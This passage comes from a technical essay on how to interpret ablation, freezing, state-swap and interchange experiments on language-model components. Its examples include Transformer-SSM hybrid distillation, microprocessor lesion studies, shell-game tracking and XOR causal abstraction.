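A penalty might show which parts of an architecture are hard to replace, even if it doesn't establish that the architecture needs them. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) used penalties this way to turn a Transformer into a hybrid.

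1. They zeroed each of the 512 attention heads of Llama-3.2-1B in turn and measured how far accuracy fell on an artificial task, which was to look up the value stored under a key.
2. They kept the heads with the largest drops and replaced all the others with recurrent heads based on Mamba-2.
3. They trained the recurrent heads so that each layer's output matched the original, then trained the whole hybrid to match the original model's predictions.

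The table shows average accuracy as a share of the original model's. Most of the five benchmarks in the retrieval group require finding details in the text, while the knowledge group mainly tests facts and common sense.

| Attention heads kept | Retrieval group | Knowledge group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.2% | 101.4% |
| 5 | 88.3% | 100.1% |
| 10 | 95.0% | 101.3% |
| 20 | 95.8% | 101.9% |
| All 512, with the same kind of training | 98.2% | 103.0% |

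Keeping ten heads, or 2% of the total, was enough to recover 95% of the retrieval performance. The knowledge group needed none once the recurrent heads had trained. In a second model, from the Qwen family, keeping ten heads instead of none raised the retrieval share from 52.1% to 96.4%.

Bick and colleagues chose the heads using an artificial task that is also in the retrieval group, which makes the recovery look larger than it is. On the other four benchmarks, keeping ten heads raises the first model's share from about 66% to 93%. This is still a large effect, and it shows that the ranking carries over to tasks that were not used to produce it.

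Bick and colleagues also compared their choice of heads with hybrids that kept whole layers of attention. Keeping layers 1, 6 and 11, with 96 heads, recovered 82.1% of retrieval performance, while keeping layers 4, 9 and 14 recovered 95.5%. Two of the highest-ranked heads are in layers 4 and 9. The choice of heads therefore matters more than their number. A hybrid with ten random heads would be a more direct control for the ranking.

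The ranking predicts which heads these recurrent heads could learn to replace under this training procedure. It doesn't show that the other 502 heads did nothing in the original model, because the hybrid has new heads in their place. It also wouldn't reliably identify heads that back each other up. The method apparently missed few such heads here, since the first hybrid with ten heads scored 99.0% on the artificial task, compared with 99.3% for the original.

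Bick and colleagues also tested how much recurrent state a hybrid needs by keeping 20 attention heads and training hybrids with progressively smaller states. Reducing the state dimension from 64 to 8 lowered the retrieval share from 95.8% to 90.0%, and reducing it to 4 lowered it to 81.0%. The knowledge group hardly changed. Without any attention, even the full-sized state had recovered only about half of the retrieval performance. The amount of state a hybrid needs therefore depends on its other components and on the task being tested.

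The recurrent heads still took part in retrieval after this training. Zeroing the finished hybrid's heads one at a time brought accuracy on the artificial task below 70% for 11 of the 20 attention heads and 5 of the 492 recurrent heads. Those five are necessary given the hybrid's weights, although the original model did the same task without any recurrent heads.

### Recovery after brief retraining

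Training a new model for every ablation often takes too much compute. A test that needs less is to remove the part from the trained model and briefly train the remaining weights. Suppose the penalty is 0.7 nats at first and falls to 0.05 after further training on 0.1% of the original amount of text. The original weights depended on the part, but a small adjustment let the model do almost as well without it. An intact copy should receive the same extra training for comparison, because that training may lower its loss too.

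The extra training that cut the looped model Sona's penalty for stopping early by 81% comes close to this test.

If the penalty remains high after extra training, the result is harder to interpret. The architecture may need the component, or the extra training may have been too short. The extra training also starts from weights learned with the component active, and a model trained without it from the beginning might have found a different solution.

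Recovery after retraining can also mislead when the removed part has been replaced. According to Benfeghoul and colleagues, researchers have reported that converted Transformers regain their performance after training on about 0.02% of the original data or less. Their own converted Mistral-7B regained 96% of the original's average accuracy, but the recovery came from the short attention window, not from the linear attention. An experimenter therefore has to repeat the inference-time ablation after retraining to find out which part the recovered performance depends on.

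### Training with parts missing

How a model is trained can also change its later penalties without changing what its architecture can do. Benfeghoul and colleagues report that their remedies, which include randomly switching off the attention window during conversion, recover most of the original performance while the model makes real use of its linear attention. Ablating the linear path would therefore give different results for two conversions of the same Transformer, even if both had the same overall score.

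Related methods drop whole attention heads or layers during training so that the model doesn't rely on only a few of them. A low penalty in such a model may mean only that it was trained to run without the component.

A model trained to tolerate one kind of disruption can still fail under another. In the test by Zhou and colleagues, looped models trained with varying numbers of passes got none of 512 test sequences entirely right when each position was frozen as soon as its answer appeared.

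### When the actual weights are what matters

For some purposes, whether another model could do without the component is irrelevant, and an inference-time ablation asks the right question.

Pruning is the clearest case. If an engineer plans to delete a part and run the model without retraining it, the penalty measures how much the loss will rise. This includes any rise caused by distribution shift, because the pruned model will run under the same unfamiliar conditions. If the engineer plans to retrain, the penalties can still help to choose what to keep. Bick and colleagues chose the attention heads for their hybrid models by inference-time ablation, and their smallest hybrids use 11 megabytes of memory for a text of 4,096 tokens, compared with 134 for the original Transformer.

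The same applies to monitoring. An operator who watches a recurrent state for signs of a certain topic needs to know whether the deployed model's output depends on that state. Knowing that a different model, trained without the state, could have produced the same output would not reassure the operator. A low penalty also matters, because the model may have another route to the same output that the monitor doesn't cover.

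An explanation of why a deployed model gave a particular answer is also about its actual weights. But here the experimenter has to separate the effect of missing information from the effect of distribution shift, because the shift occurs only in the experiment and played no part in the original answer.

In all three uses, the result applies to one set of weights, so the operator should repeat the ablation after any further training.

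## What further evidence would show how the component works?

Even a large loss penalty that holds up against every control for distribution shift may not show how the component works. Suppose an experimenter resets a recurrent state to zero at every step, and the loss rises by 0.2 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. At least four kinds of component could produce that result.

| What the state does | Where the 0.2 nats come from | Effect of freezing the state instead |
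|---|---|---|
| Stores facts | 20 tokens that repeat an earlier name or number, at 10 nats each | The model lacks only facts introduced after the freeze |
| Tracks a changing situation | 50 tokens that depend on the current situation, at 4 nats each | The model continues with an outdated situation |
| Sets a scale | Every token, at 0.2 nats | Little, if the scale is steady |
| Acts as a constant bias | Every token, at 0.2 nats | None |

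A state sets a scale if its output mainly makes the residual stream vector longer, so that everything else in the stream is smaller after normalisation. A state acts as a constant bias if it adds the same vector regardless of the text. A state can do either without containing any information about the text.

A state from another text usually has a normal scale and bias but the wrong content, so substituting one helps show whether the component's effect depends on content or only on scale and bias. *LatentPort* (Villani, 2026) took the attention memory and recurrent states of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model after it had processed 4,096 tokens of a book, and converted them for use in the 9-billion-parameter model, which continued without processing the text itself. Over 64 books, the loss was 2.37 nats with the right book's memory, 3.32 with another book's and 3.25 with none, so the benefit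 came from the content.

That comparison swapped the attention memory along with the recurrent states. Adding the recurrent states to the right book's attention memory lowered the loss from 3.12 to 2.37, but some of this drop could come from giving the layers a state of normal size. Combining the right book's attention memory with another book's recurrent states would show how much of the drop depends on the states coming from the right book.

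### Lesions of a microprocessor

Even well-run ablations can suggest functions that the parts don't have. Jonas and Kording demonstrated this in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by simulating an early video game console's processor, which engineers understand completely. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether it could still start Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two.

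If removing a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, the ablation shows that the game won't start without that transistor, but not that the transistor's function is to run the game. Jonas and Kording call the finding of a "Donkey Kong transistor" "grossly misleading", because the transistors form simple circuits, such as adders, that aren't specific to any game.

The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. If freezing a layer raises the loss on French text but not on English text, the layer might store which language the text is in. It might instead just pass on the previous token, which would matter more in French if the tokenizer splits French words into more pieces.

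Jonas and Kording suggest a partial remedy. They write that the lesions could have produced more meaningful results if the processor had repeated a single arithmetic operation. Experimenters can often create similar conditions for a language model by writing text that requires one operation and little else.

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, argue that removing one element at a time can mislead. In a small network they evolved to play Space Invaders, removing neuron 0 had little effect on the score, but cutting only its connection to itself did more damage than any other single removal. When they removed elements in many combinations and calculated Shapley values, neuron 0 ranked first.

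This example is close to a freezing experiment, because a neuron's connection to itself carries its value from one step to the next. A neuron without that connection probably sends misleading signals to the rest of the network, while a missing neuron sends none. Joint removals ranked the neurons better, but a rank doesn't describe what a neuron computes.

Another reply is that lesion studies never needed to assign functions to places. According to *From Action to Cognition*, their main contribution has been to separate the components of a mental ability, wherever those are in the brain. This is a fair defense of the method, but an experimenter who freezes a particular state usually wants to claim that the state performs a particular function, and this defense gives up that claim.

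One could also object that the processor was designed, whereas a neural network is trained. Jonas and Kording accept that brains and processors differ greatly, but see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains. With a processor, we can check a method's results against the known answer. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) points out that trained networks don't allow this check, and warns that testing methods on simple, hand-picked cases favors methods that find simple mechanisms.

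### Predicting which tokens suffer

An experimenter who thinks a state stores names can predict, before the test, that freezing it will raise the loss on later mentions of names that appeared after the freeze and have since left the attention window. The loss should not change on names still inside the window or on equally rare words that don't depend on earlier text. If the chosen tokens make up 1% of the text and account for 80% of the penalty, the state is unlikely to be just a scale or a bias, since either should affect all kinds of tokens.

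Hutchins and colleagues found the names in the books they studied by looking at the largest differences in loss, so testing the hypothesis would require other books.

A successful prediction doesn't show that the state contains the names. If the state instead helped an attention layer find them, freezing it would raise the loss on the same tokens. The recurrent block in Qwen3.5-9B helps attention in this way with word pairs.

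### Dissociation

*Methods matter*, a primer on lesion research, defines a dissociation as damage to one brain area that impairs function A but not function B. In a double dissociation, damage to a different area also impairs B but not A.

A single dissociation, in which damage to one component harms task 1 more than task 2, may only show that task 1 is harder, since almost any damage will harm a harder task more. Difficulty can't explain a double dissociation, in which damage to another component harms task 2 more, because each task would have to be harder than the other. Tests of Qwen3.5-4B by Afendulev and colleagues came close to a double dissociation. Losing the recurrent state mainly harmed the choice of language, while losing the context's keys and values mainly harmed word lookup.

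Double dissociations can mislead too. If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two form a double dissociation, yet neither transistor has anything to do with its game. Fakhar and Hilgetag add that the method still relies on single removals. In animals, a second lesion sometimes restores an ability that a first one destroyed (the Sprague effect), so the area damaged first can't have been strictly necessary for the ability. *Technical considerations of a game-theoretical approach for lesion symptom mapping* cites similar doubts about single and double dissociations.

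A dissociation can also occur within one state. In *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models*, Dräger (2026) trained small recurrent networks to copy eight symbols two, three or four times and then output a stop token. The networks receive no input while copying, so the state has to store both the symbols and the number of copies.

In one type of network, a linear state space model, the state consists of 64 pairs of numbers, and each pair rotates at its own rate. Dräger took the part of the state that differs between two copy counts and rotated it by a random angle in each pair. The models then stopped at the intended step in only 1.5% to 4.7% of runs, but still copied at least 99.9% of the symbols correctly. Because copying remained accurate, general damage can't explain the timing errors.

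### Changing a state by degrees

If part of a state represents a quantity, larger changes to that part should move the answers further, by predictable amounts. General damage would make the answers worse without moving them to the predicted values.

Dräger found a direction in the linear models' state that sets the number of copies. Adding r − 3 times this direction to a run with three copies should produce r copies. Dräger fitted the direction on targets of one, two and five copies, then tested it on new sequences. A target of four copies, which was not used in the fitting, succeeded every time in all five models. Over targets of one, two, four and five copies, the whole output was correct in 91% to 97% of runs, compared with at most 0.1% for random directions of the same length. The method failed at six copies.

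In Dräger's other networks, which are nonlinear, a successful edit is consistent with two explanations. The edit, fitted on separate sequences, made the networks stop exactly one copy early, and the whole output was correct for 94.4% of new sequences. The networks might track the copies remaining and the position within the current copy, or they might count down the total symbols remaining. Every sequence had eight symbols, so the edit would have the same effect under either explanation. Dräger notes that varying the sequence length would distinguish the two.

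Results from larger models are less clear. Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, asked language models to count identical items and looked for the running count inside six open models. They shifted the part of the internal vectors that tracks the count by up to eight items in either direction, at many positions in the list. If a model simply used this value, its answer would move by one for each item of shift. The answer moved by 0.52 in Gemma 4 26B, 0.43 in gpt-oss-20b, 0.20 in gpt-oss-120b and at most 0.07 in the other three. Random changes of the same size at the same layers did not move the answer in the intended direction. In the three responsive models, the edited values therefore influence the answer but don't fully determine it.

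Dai and Fan could also read the count from the vector at the last token of the prompt. But editing that value left the answer unchanged at nearly every layer in every model. A state can therefore contain information that an experimenter can easily extract but that the model doesn't use at that point.

### Swapping states

In a state swap, the experimenter runs the model on two texts, a donor and a recipient, and copies the state from the donor run into the recipient run at a chosen step. The recipient run then continues. If the state carries the relevant information, the model should give the answer that fits the donor text.

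Damage can make a model wrong, but it seldom produces one particular wrong answer, and the chance that it does depends on the number of possible answers. With three options, random guessing matches the donor a third of the time, so a match rate of 40% would be weak evidence. The looped models of Zhou and colleagues matched the donor for 24 steps in all 237 pairs, which guessing could not have produced.

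A swap needs a sham edit, in which the experimenter uses the same code to copy the recipient's own state back into it. The model's answer should stay the same. The donor and recipient texts should also differ only in the property under study, because copying a state from an unrelated text changes many things at once.

#### Tracking a ball under cups

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Vision Language Models Solve the Shell Game*, used a swap to find where a video model keeps the position of a ball hidden under one of three identical cups. They started from Qwen3.5-4B, which has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and eight attention layers. After each group of frames, they recomputed each attention layer's keys and values from the layer's output instead of its input, so the layer's result for one group feeds into the same layer at the next group. Unlike a fixed-size recurrent state, this cache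 grows with the video, but it carries results forward in a similar way.

The modified model learned from games with up to 30 swaps of the cups and answered 99% of games with 50 swaps correctly. The same model without the modification scored 38% after fine-tuning, close to the 33% expected from guessing.

Halfway through one game, the researchers replaced parts of the model's memory with those from another game.

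| Copied from the other game | Later answers that switched to the other game |
|---|---|
| The whole recurrent attention cache | 98% |
| The cache for the last group of frames only | 83% |
| The states of all Gated DeltaNet layers | 0% |

The 83% result, from copying only the last group, is more informative than the 98% result, from copying the whole cache. The whole cache holds everything the attention layers have stored about the video so far, so a model that recomputed the ball's position from all past frames might also switch. Copying only the last group leaves the earlier frames of the original game in place, and the model still mostly follows the other game. The Gated DeltaNet states partly serve as a control, since exchanging them did not switch the answers, but Ye and colleagues report no sham edit.

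They also switched the recurrence off in some attention layers of the trained model. With recurrence only in layers 1 to 4, the model named the ball's position correctly after 98.8% of swaps 31 to 50. Switching recurrence off only in layer 4 reduced this to 37.7%. But models trained with recurrence in only four of the eight layers did not learn both types of game within 2,500 steps, so not all the layers needed for learning the task were needed afterwards.

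Ye and colleagues conclude that the state is in the cache of attention layer 4 alone, mostly in the latest group of frames. Their evidence comes from ablations and from probes that read the ball's position from the layer's output. These results show that layer 4 matters, but layers 1 to 3 were also active in the successful run. Copying only layer 4's cache from another game would test the claim more directly.

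Removing older frames also lowered accuracy on games with 50 swaps, from 99% to 91% when only the last eight groups of frames were kept and to 55% when only the last four were kept. The model may need information from the older frames, or it may perform poorly with a cache much shorter than it had in training.

The 0% for the Gated DeltaNet states doesn't show that such states are unimportant in general. Ye and colleagues explain that layers of this kind can't follow an arbitrary series of swaps. The model was also trained to give the ball's position after every group of frames, which may have led it to store the position there. All of these results come from one fine-tuned model playing one kind of game.

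#### Tracking objects in a text

Dai and Fan ran a swap test on Gemma 4 26B, using written histories in which named objects start at named locations and then change places. They copied residual stream vectors at 12 or 13 tokens, from layer 8 upwards, rather than a recurrent state. The study is useful here mainly for its controls.

The researchers discarded their first design because the edit had in effect replaced a line of the text. The donor differed from the recipient in its last swap, and copying the vectors for that line changed the model's answers to the donor's object locations in 144 of 144 questions, as intended. But when asked what the last swap had been, the model also gave the donor's swap in 48 of 48 cases.

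In the second design, the two histories differed only in the first of two swaps, which the donor history either replaced with another swap or left out. The researchers copied the vectors for the second swap, which had the same wording in both histories. The table shows how often the model answered with the donor's location when asked about objects whose locations differed between the histories.

| Objects | First swap in the donor | Sham edit | Copied vectors | Whole attention cache copied |
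|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Replaced | 16% | 56% | 71% |
| 3 | Left out | 33% | 59% | 78% |
| 4 | Replaced | 13% | 29% | 65% |
| 4 | Left out | 39% | 47% | 92% |
| 5 | Replaced | 13% | 28% | 76% |
| 5 | Left out | 32% | 44% | 91% |

In every row, the donor's location came up more often with the copied vectors than with the sham edit. Over all 738 questions, the rates were 42% with the copied vectors, 22% with the sham edit and 77% with the whole cache. The vectors therefore carry some information about the current locations, but well under half of what the whole cache carries. In the fourth row, the difference between the copied vectors and the sham edit is only eight questions out of 96, which could be chance.

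The sham rates are probably high because the model makes mistakes of its own. If it fails to apply the first swap, it gives the same answer as a donor that left that swap out, and the sham rates are highest in the rows with such donors.

The model still reported the first swap correctly in every history, so this time the edit had not overwritten the text. But the edit did some general damage. When the prompt stated the current locations outright, the model answered 36 to 44 of 48 questions correctly, compared with all 48 without an edit.

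The effect also depended on the model answering immediately. When it could reason in writing first, it repaired the error by going through the history again, and gave the correct location in 38 of 39 cases where the edit had previously changed the answer. The results cover one model and histories of only two swaps, and they don't show whether the copied vectors contain the locations or information that later layers use to work them out.

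### Testing a stated algorithm

A swap is a stricter test if the experimenter first writes down the algorithm that the network supposedly follows. Researchers call this an interchange test, and it has four steps.

1. State an algorithm with named variables, such as "keep the ball's position P and update it at each swap".
2. Choose the part of the network that should hold P.
3. Set P in the algorithm to its value from another input, and work out the answer.
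4. Copy the chosen part of the network from its run on that other input, and check whether the network gives the same answer.

Suppose the ball is under cup 3 halfway through game A, and cups 1 and 2 then swap places, so the answer is cup 3. In game B, the ball is under cup 2 halfway through, and cups 2 and 3 then swap places, so the answer is also cup 3. If the experimenter copies P from game B into game A, the algorithm starts from cup 2, applies A's swap and arrives at cup 1. Neither game gives this answer by itself, so a network that answers "cup 1" can't just be repeating a stored answer from B.

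*Causal Abstraction* (2023) defines interchange intervention accuracy as the share of such tests where the network and the algorithm agree. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) describes it as a graded measure of how faithful an explanation is. Asiaee also lists a related method, causal scrubbing, which replaces internal values with values from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is right, the model's behavior should not change.

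A perfect score doesn't guarantee that the algorithm is the only one that fits. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One of several ways to compute XOR is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then accept either case.

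One study tested two algorithms for XOR on every possible group of neurons in a network. Both passed perfectly, with 159 perfect ways to match their variables to the network. As networks got larger, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to about 3,700, and fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

They also tried the opposite approach, looking first for parts of the network that compute XOR on their own. They found 85 in the small network, and these had an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each.

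Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Méloux and colleagues discuss a pragmatic view, on which an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control the network, and several different explanations can meet that standard. They compare this to physics, where two formulations of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but predict the same results. They suggest stricter criteria for finding out which algorithm the network actually runs, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

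The size of the problem in language models is unknown. XOR has only four input combinations, so few experiments could distinguish two algorithms that compute it. When the researchers trained a network on up to four logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell, which suggests that richer tasks rule more of them out. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models has to show why it would.

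For a recurrent state, an experimenter should name the rival algorithms and look for inputs on which they predict different answers after a swap. Varying the sequence length in Dräger's task would be such a test. This method cannot distinguish rivals that predict the same answers after every possible swap.

| Pattern of results | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Large mean penalty | The trained model's predictions depend on the component | Whether the state contains anything about the text |
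| Penalty on tokens named in advance | The component serves that kind of prediction | Whether it stores the information or helps other layers find it |
| Double dissociation | The two parts contribute differently, and difficulty is not the reason | What either part computes, and whether the tasks match its function |
| Graded edit moves the answer by the predicted amount | The model uses that part of the state as a quantity | Other quantities that would change in step with it |
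| Information is readable, but editing it changes nothing | The model does not use that value at that point | Whether the model uses the information elsewhere or in another form |
| Swap gives the donor's answer, and a sham edit does not | The copied state carries information that determines the answer | Which part of the state matters, and whether the edit replaced the text |
| Interchange test passes, including answers that neither run gave | The state behaves like the stated variable on the tested inputs | Other algorithms that make the same predictions |
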